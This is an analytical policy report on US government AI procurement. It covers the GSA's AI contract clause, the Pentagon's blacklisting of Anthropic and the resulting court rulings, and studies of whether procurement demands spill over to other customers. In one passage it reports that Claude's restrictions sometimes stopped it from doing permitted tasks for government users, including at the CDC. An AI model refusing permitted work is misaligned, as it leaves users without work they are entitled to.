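Several passages of the final clause closely follow commenters' requests. The Coalition for Common Sense proposed wording that would limit the clause to data submitted directly to a model, and GSA adopted much of it. The BSA asked GSA to delete the words "in its original form", which limited suppliers' ownership of material they brought to the job, and GSA deleted them. Will quotes an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia who wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data. Tillipman proposed a test for when records of the government's use of a model reveal how the government works, and the final clause contains a similar one.

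The requests came first and some of the wording matches, so the commenters very probably influenced GSA. In this case suppliers changed the buyer's terms, whereas supporters of government purchasing hope the buyer will influence suppliers. Suppliers could also decline to sell. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, warned after September that parts of the clause could still make it harder for technology companies to participate in the public sector market.

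GSA kept other terms despite objections. The clause still overrides a supplier's own commercial terms, although the Coalition for Common Sense wanted it to override only those about the security of government data. Suppliers must still send daily updates after a security incident, which the BSA had said would take time away from fixing it. The BSA also wanted GSA to replace its own undisclosed tests with widely accepted public ones, but GSA kept the right to run its own.

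The government also strengthened its right to suspend a model. Under the drafts, a suspension would have lasted until the supplier fixed the problem, but the final clause doesn't tie suspension to a problem. In return, suppliers got a limit on their costs. If the government ends an order because of the supplier's failure, the supplier must pay to remove the system, but only up to 25% of the order's value. The June draft had left the percentage blank.

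These terms are not permanent. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, which let it act at once, and formal rulemaking will follow with another round of public comments. Sellers can then try again to weaken the clause, and advocacy groups can ask for more.

### Vouching for someone else's model

Many federal suppliers are integrators, and the drafts called for them to make promises about models they hadn't built. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for the model developer's compliance with the whole clause, even though it gets the model through a click-through agreement it can't negotiate.

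In June GSA offered to let such companies show they had been careful by either writing the relevant duties into their contract with the developer or getting a statement from the developer that it had carried them out. The Coalition for Common Sense said neither would work, because the major developers sell on fixed terms and don't sign statements for individual customers. An integrator would also have had to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether the developer had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies. Developers typically don't share that information with customers.

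The BSA described the difficulty as having to "flow up" requirements. A flow-down clause works when the company imposing it has power over its supplier, as a main contractor does when it hires a subcontractor for a particular job. But an integrator usually signs one general agreement with a developer and uses the model for all its customers. Three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, complained to GSA in June that the clause would make contractors liable for what their AI subcontractors did.

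These objections come mostly from sellers that would save money if GSA accepted them. Large companies negotiate with developers, at least over price, and an integrator the size of Microsoft could presumably get a signed statement. The complaint is much more convincing when it comes from the 200-person company, because a developer would hardly notice losing its business.

The final clause makes the integrator's task easier. According to The Legal 500, the integrator can rely partly on its suppliers' existing audit reports and certificates, as both trade groups had asked. This reduces the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have such certificates. If a developer retires a model, the integrator has five business days after the developer's notice to tell the government. It has to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. But an integrator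 may still be responsible for meeting requirements that depend on a model it doesn't control. The Coalition for Common Sense had wanted full protection for integrators whose developers refused to cooperate.

The Coalition for Common Sense also suggested that GSA negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those whose terms it had accepted. Integrators could then choose a model from the list. GSA is in a much better position to negotiate than a small company, and it had already dealt with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when it added their products to the Schedule. Under this arrangement, the government would put its demand directly to the company that trains the model.

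### Protecting data and changing models

Most of the clause protects the government's own information. MeriTalk reports that suppliers can't train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. They must keep it separate from other customers' data, and generally store and process it only in agreed locations or in cloud services that have passed a federal security review. When the contract ends, they must delete the data, any backups, and the weights of any model they fine-tuned for the government. These are product safeguards, though stricter than those most business customers get.

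One of the data rules may make misuse harder to catch. The June draft required suppliers to prevent their staff from viewing government data during normal operations. The Coalition for Common Sense asked whether this prohibited people from reviewing conversations for safety or abuse. According to Will, the final clause gives security and support companies access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. That may not cover a developer's employee checking whether an official is using the model for something dangerous.

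The accuracy requirement goes further into the developer's work because it covers how a supplier designs and trains a model. But it applies to the developer only if the developer handles government data. A developer that runs the model itself does handle that data, and the integrator has to pass on the duties that apply. If the integrator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer never receives the data, so the integrator has no duties to pass on. The integrator can change its instructions to the model and check the answers, but it can't redo the original training.

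Nvidia's principle makes sense for protecting data, since a company that never sees the government's files can't leak them. But it works badly for broader safety, because a model's dangerous abilities come largely from how its developer trained it, regardless of who later handles the customer's data.

The human oversight rules also place few demands on developers. The March draft required a system to report which model handled a request and why, and to supply links and relevant excerpts for the sources it used. The BSA worried that the June version would force suppliers to reveal a model's internal reasoning. According to MeriTalk, under the final clause the system has to summarize only the steps it records and doesn't have to explain the model's reasoning. Officials can use the summary to investigate a bad answer, but a system that already keeps such records may need little more than a way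 to display them.

Two other terms come closer to requiring safer models. A supplier must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, and the government can run its own safety tests. An ordinary customer would have to negotiate for either term.

The supplier can give notice of a change after making it. GSA's March draft set no minimum score for the safety tests and didn't require developers to check for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. GSA's later revisions mostly reduced what suppliers had to do. If a model failed a government test, the agency could stop using it, but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

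It is too early to know whether suppliers are complying. By early December the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks. GSA did not plan to start adding it to Schedule contracts until November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### California and the European Union

California's purchasing rules focus more on people outside the contract. In a March 2026 executive order, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend new certifications for AI suppliers. Companies would explain how they prevent their products from spreading illegal content, showing harmful bias or violating civil rights.

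The order instructed state agencies and didn't itself bind suppliers. A certification in which a company describes its own policies would have the same weakness as the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets unless the state checked the answers. The state would also have to write the requirement into its contracts, and Kim and Kesari found few fairness provisions in the state contracts they studied.

The European Union's model contract clauses for AI require more of suppliers. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as one that helps decide who receives a public benefit. It requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, document how the system works and what data went into it, keep logs, allow human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. The public body can audit the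 supplier's compliance. A lighter version covers lower-risk systems.

Public bodies don't have to use the clauses, but a supplier that signs a contract containing them has to follow them. Much of the full version repeats duties from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so if suppliers complied, it would be hard to tell whether the contracts or the law was responsible. The lighter version would be a better test of the contracts' effect, because it covers systems for which the Act doesn't generally require the same safeguards. There is little public evidence of how often public bodies use either version or whether suppliers comply.

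European integrators face much the same problem as American ones, because they need the developer's help to describe how it trained the underlying model.

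## What happened when the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions

GSA dropped its ban on model refusals after suppliers objected. The Pentagon made a similar demand of Anthropic. When the company refused to lift two usage restrictions, the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and tried to make military contractors cut all ties with the company.

### How the agreement fell apart

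US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which recounts the dispute in detail. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it gave Anthropic the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

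Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it by itself.

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft terms by email from December. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general policy.

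A military operation that month worsened the dispute. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, based on press reports that Anthropic filed in court. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

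Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

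At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3 he signed formal designations under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

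### The two sides' reasons

Anthropic had a separate reason for each restriction. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, though a better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A promise to obey the law wouldn't resolve this concern, because Anthropic thought the law was out of date. The company also considers domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

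Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to a private company setting the limits. Its spokesman said in February that it didn't want mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But it didn't want to need a supplier's permission for anything the law allowed. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also feared that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle.

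Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He worries about the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, since a commander needs to know what a tool will do, but they don't explain why it had to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon also accepted OpenAI's explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance within days of the break with Anthropic, so the wording alone can't have ruled out a deal.

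The fear of a remote shutdown had little basis. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude or change a model the Pentagon has installed. To alter Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

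### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two places because challenges to a designation under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the designation under the other law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Judge Rita Lin in California.

In early rulings, Lin blocked all the measures before her on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The Pentagon reaffirmed that designation on June 3, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

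The table compares the final decisions. It draws on Lin's order, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a summary by lawyers in National Law Review.

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
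| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whether a hostile motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Came too late | Came soon enough, given the urgency |
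| Less drastic measures | The Pentagon gave no sign of having considered them | The Pentagon could reasonably reject them |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at hidden sabotage, such as malicious code from a hostile supplier, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusion because section 4713 is broader.

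The D.C. Circuit's argument depends on the meanings of "manipulate" and "deny". It took "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling something skillfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. In the majority's view, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, it manipulates its product's design in a way that denies the customer some functions, whatever its reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

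Katsas also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. In one case Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The Pentagon had a version made for its own work. But Katsas was also concerned that Anthropic could train later versions to follow restrictions that so far existed only in the contract. That concern has some basis, because the Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual battlefield situation.

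### Whether the government retaliated

The difference between the laws doesn't explain why the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

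Lin found that the government couldn't show this. The same two restrictions had been in place while the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and praised its work. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the disagreement became public. In the four-page memo that was the government's main justification, Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. He had also been negotiating the contract himself, whereas the Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief.

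Lin found other government actions hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if he thought the company might sabotage it. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after designating Anthropic a risk.

The D.C. Circuit drew the opposite conclusion from some of the same history. In the court's view, only Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" changed its relationship with the Pentagon. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal even after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

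The two findings are partly compatible. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a decision to keep Claude out of Pentagon work, which a customer might well make after failed negotiations. Lin was also reviewing orders that banned Claude from unrelated agencies and required contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. A contract dispute doesn't explain those orders nearly as well. But the two courts disagree about why Hegseth designated the company on March 3.

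Lin didn't rule that the Pentagon had to use Claude. She wrote that nobody disputed its freedom to choose its own supplier.

### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision because she thought the majority had misread "otherwise manipulate". The phrase ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so Henderson read it as covering only similar, "intentionally subversive" acts. She also found support in the law's history, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association.

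She argued that under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. This matters for every developer that restricts how customers use its models. The National Law Review summary adds that, on that reading, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government its product, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" it.

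OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover them too. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The law also requires the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less drastic measure would work. But the majority accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude, so these requirements may not restrain the Pentagon much.

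Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13. The government urged the full court to refuse on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant it. It cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. These are some evidence for the prediction, but three cases are a small sample. The two sides didn't appear close to a settlement. Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

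National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding for now, despite Anthropic's victory in California. The designation bars Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not from the rest of the government. The exclusion could extend to civilian agencies after a review, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

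### What Anthropic stood to lose

The Pentagon's own spending gave it little leverage. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in the agreement's maximum total value of $200 million in just over a day.

The threat to Anthropic's other sales was much larger. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most the Pentagon could have paid it in a year. Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate, because it was asking the court for urgent help.

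Hegseth's announcement could have done even more damage if companies had taken it literally. Google and Microsoft both work for the Pentagon and resell Claude, and Anthropic gets almost half its revenue through cloud providers. A ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have forced both companies to choose between Anthropic and the military. The government later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order this. But the order remained in place for almost a month before Lin blocked it, and by then contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude.

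More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or questions about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another developer's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. According to Mondaq, contractors had to certify that they didn't use Claude and had to rebuild internal tools around other models.

The government's lawyers took a much narrower position in court than Hegseth had on social media. They said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under the section 3252 designation, contractors could also use it as an ordinary tool for writing software for a Pentagon system.

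The surviving designation is harder to interpret, because it bars contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor may not know whether that includes an accounting program that runs on Claude, or a tool shared by staff on military and civilian projects. Some may find it easier to drop Anthropic altogether. The Pentagon can therefore cause a developer to lose customers who were legally allowed to stay.

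### What happened to Anthropic's sales

Despite the dispute, Anthropic took in more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. The D.C. Circuit was skeptical that the designation had ruined Anthropic's reputation, since investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion after the exclusion. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, the company was worth almost $2 trillion.

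These figures don't prove that the designation was harmless. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, and rapid growth among software companies could hide a loss of that size. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That wording is more cautious than the claim of billions already lost, but companies also choose such wording for legal reasons. Comparing sales to defense contractors with sales to similar companies that do no military work would provide much better evidence than total revenue.

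The surge in Claude downloads during the ChatGPT boycott suggests that Anthropic may also have gained customers by refusing. Downloads bring in little money compared with large business contracts, so these new users probably didn't make up for billions in lost sales. Still, a public refusal can bring a developer some business.

Lin's injunction also limited the damage by stopping the government-wide ban within a month, which gave agencies and companies outside defense a reason to wait. A company that couldn't afford to sue, or that depended on the Pentagon for half its revenue, might have given in before a judge ruled.

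### How easily the Pentagon replaced Claude

Hegseth was right that other developers would sell to the Pentagon. OpenAI did so within hours, and by May eight companies had accepted "lawful operational use" of their technology.

Not every developer gave up all its limits. OpenAI's amended contract forbids intentional domestic surveillance, but its clause on autonomous weapons depends on existing law and policy, so that restriction would disappear if the Pentagon changed its policy and no law required it. Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold regardless of law or policy. In an internal memo, Amodei called the protections OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his company's place.

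Employees of OpenAI and Google, speaking for themselves, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but their employers still signed agreements with the Pentagon. If several leading developers had refused the same terms, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace Claude. Competition among sellers gives power to a large buyer as well as to scattered customers, and the Pentagon used that power to get fewer restrictions.

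Replacing Claude took time. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to the CNBC report quoted by Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon's removal order allowed 180 days for the change. By November, Michael said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain.

Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, also gave the government a reason to keep talking to the company. In April Anthropic announced that it would let selected organizations use Mythos to find and fix security flaws, and senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together. News reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which had just called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. In May Michael described Mythos as a "separate national security moment"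 that the whole government was handling. The Pentagon could replace a general-purpose model with a competitor's, but it didn't want to go without an unusually good one.

### The restrictions that survived

Anthropic made most of its concessions before Hegseth threatened it. It had already loosened its rules for the Pentagon, and in the negotiations it offered to drop every restriction except the two bans. Ordinary bargaining with a government customer therefore changed the developer's terms. The ultimatum and the designations put far more money at risk but didn't get Anthropic to drop the two bans.

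Michael still complains about more than two restrictions. In November he said Anthropic's terms prevented its software from being used for battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState reports that the company had allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. Both accounts could be accurate if Michael was thinking partly of contractors, who may buy Claude on ordinary commercial terms.

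Anthropic could have dropped the two bans with little practical difficulty. It had no technical way to enforce them, and removing them from the contract wouldn't have required changing the model. The company refused because it thought the uses were dangerous and because giving in would, in its words, "contradict our deeply held values". A developer that cared less about these uses could have accepted the Pentagon's terms and given up almost nothing, so Anthropic's resistance is poor evidence of how other developers would respond to the same threat.

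The episode is also poor evidence of how developers would respond to a government that wanted more safety. The Pentagon never asked Anthropic to test its models more thoroughly or delay a release. Those measures would cost a developer much more than deleting two lines from a contract, but Anthropic would have had fewer principled objections to them.

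## Whether one buyer's requirements spread to other customers

A government that persuaded a developer to do more testing might get it only for the government's version of the model. Private customers would benefit only if the developer also changed what it sold to them. When one buyer's requirement affects other buyers, economists call the effect a spillover. There is little direct evidence of spillovers in AI, and the best studies concern buildings, cars and factories.

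### When a seller changes the product for everyone

A seller that agrees to one buyer's demand can make a separate version for that buyer or change the product for everybody. Changing it for everybody is cheaper when

n(c − b) < S

Here n is the number of other customers, c is the yearly cost of giving one of them the change, b is the extra revenue the change brings in from that customer, and S is the yearly cost of keeping a separate version. If customers dislike the change and buy less, b is negative.

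Suppose a developer has 10,000 other customers, and each year a change costs $1,200 per customer and brings in $200 per customer. Extending the change to all of them would cost a net $10 million a year. The table compares this with made-up costs for three kinds of separate version.

| What one customer asks for | Yearly cost of a separate version | Yearly cost of including everyone else | Cheaper choice |
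|---|---|---|---|
| A change in how the developer trains the model | $50 million | $10 million | Change it for everyone |
| A filter that blocks some answers | $500,000 | $10 million | Filter one customer's answers |
| A promise in the contract | $50,000 | $10 million | Promise it to one customer |

The developer would save money by giving everyone the filter only if it brought in more than $1,150 a year from each customer.

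The formula leaves out the cost of inventing the change because the developer pays it either way. But that cost can determine whether the change gets made at all. If the filter takes $5 million to design and the first customer pays for that, the developer can then offer it to other customers, who can choose whether to pay the $1,200 it costs to run.

A requirement can also spread when other buyers copy it, as when cities buy through each other's contracts or companies ask for the same certificate.

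### What AI customers share

Most customers of an AI model use the same weights, and training a second model from scratch is very expensive, so a change in training is likely to reach them all. Developers can treat customers differently much more cheaply by adding filters, changing the model's standing instructions, or offering different contract terms. Business customers, for example, got a contractual promise about training data that consumers didn't. Fine-tuning falls in between, because it changes the weights but costs far less than training a new model.

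A requirement to test for dangerous abilities should spread easily to other customers, because if a developer tests a shared model for one customer and retrains the model to fix a flaw, everyone gets the better model. A required delay need not spread. A customer that wants three months of testing before it uses a new model can stay on the old one while the developer sells the new one to everybody else. To delay the release for all customers, the buyer would have to refuse to deal with any developer that released an untested model, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for federal contracts.

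Weaker safeguards can spread in the same way. If a developer retrained its main model to satisfy a large customer that wanted fewer refusals, other people could misuse that model more easily too.

### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, measured a spillover from city governments to private builders. Some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which the nonprofit US Green Building Council runs. The policies they studied did not bind private builders, so they examined whether private builders in those cities adopted LEED anyway.

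Simcoe and Toffel had data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with such policies were larger, richer and more environmentally minded than the rest, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. They instead compared the cities with policies to cities that had similar populations and a similar share of Priuses among their cars. They left out the four largest cities, which had no good match.

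They also studied cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did. Officials in a city with a policy might have favored green projects when issuing building permits, but they had no say over permits in neighboring cities.

| | Cities with a policy | Neighboring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Cities studied, and their matches | 26 and 180 | 80 and 291 |
| Extra private buildings registered for LEED, per year of the policy | 2.1 (30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
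| Extra professionals with LEED accreditation, per year of the policy | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The percentages compare each yearly gain with the average total for the whole period. When Simcoe and Toffel looked at how registrations changed within each city over time, the gain was still statistically significant in the neighboring cities but not in the cities with a policy. Professionals in the neighboring cities had also begun to seek accreditation faster before the policies took effect, possibly because councils had already discussed the policies in public. The study is good evidence of a spillover, but the size of the spillover is uncertain.

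Simcoe and Toffel think the city policies broke a deadlock. Builders were waiting for architects and contractors who knew the LEED standard, and those professionals were waiting for enough work to justify learning it. The cities' own orders guaranteed some work. If the policies had mainly made people aware of LEED, their effect would probably have been larger where residents already cared more about the environment, but the study found no such difference.

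Something similar could happen with AI testing. If governments required independent tests, more firms would learn to run them, and private customers could then hire those firms. This would ease the shortage of laboratories that Royall describes.

In other respects AI is a much harder case. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where governments buy only a small share of the product, buyers gain little directly, or the technology is mature. Governments pay for about a quarter of maintenance and repair construction in the US but account for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Owners of LEED buildings can charge 3% to 5% more rent, while a company that pays to test whether a model will help with weapons gets no such return.

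LEED awards points for features such as bike racks and cleaned-up land, so outsiders can check much of what it requires. But a certified building doesn't necessarily use little energy, because the certificate rewards design more than measured consumption. ISO 42001 has a similar weakness. Simcoe and Toffel note that a fixed standard may even reduce quality if suppliers that would have exceeded it settle for just passing.

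### Government cars with airbags

In the 1980s the US government tried to create a market for airbags by buying cars equipped with them. Albaum (2005), a former insurance executive who sat on the board of an institute that campaigned for airbags, tells the story in *Safety Sells*. In 1981 Raymond Peck, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), canceled a rule that would have made carmakers install airbags or automatic seat belts. But Peck still thought airbags saved lives, and the companies that made them were running out of contracts, so he and Ford worked out a plan for the government to buy 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags.

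NHTSA paid to equip the cars with airbags and said it hoped manufacturers would then offer airbags to anyone who wanted them. Equipping the cars could also encourage other fleet owners to order airbags, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). Ford hoped orders from private fleets would bring the total to 35,000 cars.

The order paid for only the last stage of development. Ford already had a disused pilot plant, and its engineers took several key parts from a 1981 experimental program, according to Ford's technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*. They then adapted the system to a smaller car. Ford offered it to commercial fleets and, starting with the 1986 models, to ordinary buyers of the Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz.

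Few other customers wanted the airbag at $830. Albaum reports that the insurers' institute had expected about 5% of some 350,000 Tempos and Topazes sold in 1986 to have airbags, or about 17,500 cars. By February 1987 Ford had sold 749 cars with them. Dealers had to order the cars specially, and many seemed unenthusiastic. In May Ford temporarily cut the price to $295.

Regulation did much more. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring automatic protection in 10% of new cars from September 1986 and in all new cars from September 1989. By the end of 1988, the institute expected production of cars with driver airbags to rise from 480,000 in the 1989 model year to 3.3 million in the next. Albaum calls Dole's rule the most influential decision in the history of airbag regulation. Customers also helped, because the rule allowed automatic belts but people preferred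 airbags, especially after news stories about drivers who had walked away from serious crashes.

Albaum credits the government's contracts with helping the airbag industry survive until then. That seems plausible, but Mercedes-Benz had also begun selling cars with airbags in the US, so the technology might have survived without the Tempos.

The government's cars also produced evidence that other buyers could use. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which the airbags inflated. None of the drivers had severe or critical injuries, and 14 had moderate to serious ones. NHTSA knew of no case in which an airbag failed to inflate when it should have. These figures were easy to understand, but they come from the agency that sponsored the program, and without a comparison group they don't show how many injuries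 the airbags prevented.

A government could keep similar records of common AI faults, such as invented facts or leaked data. It couldn't do this for rare disasters, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, because there may be no cases to count. Airbags also differ from training because Ford could install them in some cars and not others. They resemble an optional AI filter, which customers can buy once somebody has paid to develop it, though they may choose not to.

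### Security reviews for cloud software

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services before US agencies use them. Amazon and Microsoft run separate government clouds to meet its requirements, while Google has put much of its ordinary commercial cloud through the review. Google's private customers therefore use systems that passed a federal review, but Amazon's and Microsoft's private customers benefit only if those companies apply the same controls to their commercial clouds.

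Anthropic's Claude Gov has FedRAMP authorization at the "High" level, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic wants to be the one good AI company in Trump's America*. An ordinary business can't tell from this whether its own version of Claude has the same protection.

Nobody seems to have measured FedRAMP's effect on private customers as carefully as Simcoe and Toffel measured the effect of the LEED policies. One could compare the security of companies' commercial products before and after the companies sought FedRAMP authorization, using similar companies that never sold to the government as a control group.

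FedRAMP is a closer precedent for AI than airbags are, because developers sell their models through the cloud services it covers. An inspector can also verify many of the things it requires, such as who has access to a system. But a model on a very secure server can still help its user plan a cyberattack, so even if FedRAMP's requirements spread to every customer, they would improve data protection but leave most developer-wide practices unchanged.

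### Factories that serve several brands

A clothing factory may sew for both Nike and a competitor. If Nike gets the factory to install better ventilation, the workers benefit whichever company's clothes they are sewing. An AI model that serves many customers is similar in this respect.

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) used Nike's records on more than 800 factories in 51 countries to examine whether the company's code of conduct had improved conditions at its suppliers. Nike's local staff graded each factory from A to D. Of the 763 factories graded more than once, 42% ended with the same grade they started with, 36% with a worse one, and 22% with a better one.

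Nike's detailed audits gave a better impression than the local staff's grades. Among the 117 factories audited more than once, the average score rose from 64 to 70 out of 100. Locke and colleagues suggest that factories may have learned to prepare their documents and coach their workers, while the local staff graded what they saw on the factory floor. Nike may also have graded more strictly over time, since its staff said the company had become more demanding. Still, AI customers could be misled in the same way, since they rely mainly on documents and have no staff on site.

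Locke and colleagues also heard that suppliers moved their fire extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming, because each code specified a different position. Even in a shared factory, suppliers found an easy way to satisfy one customer at a time.

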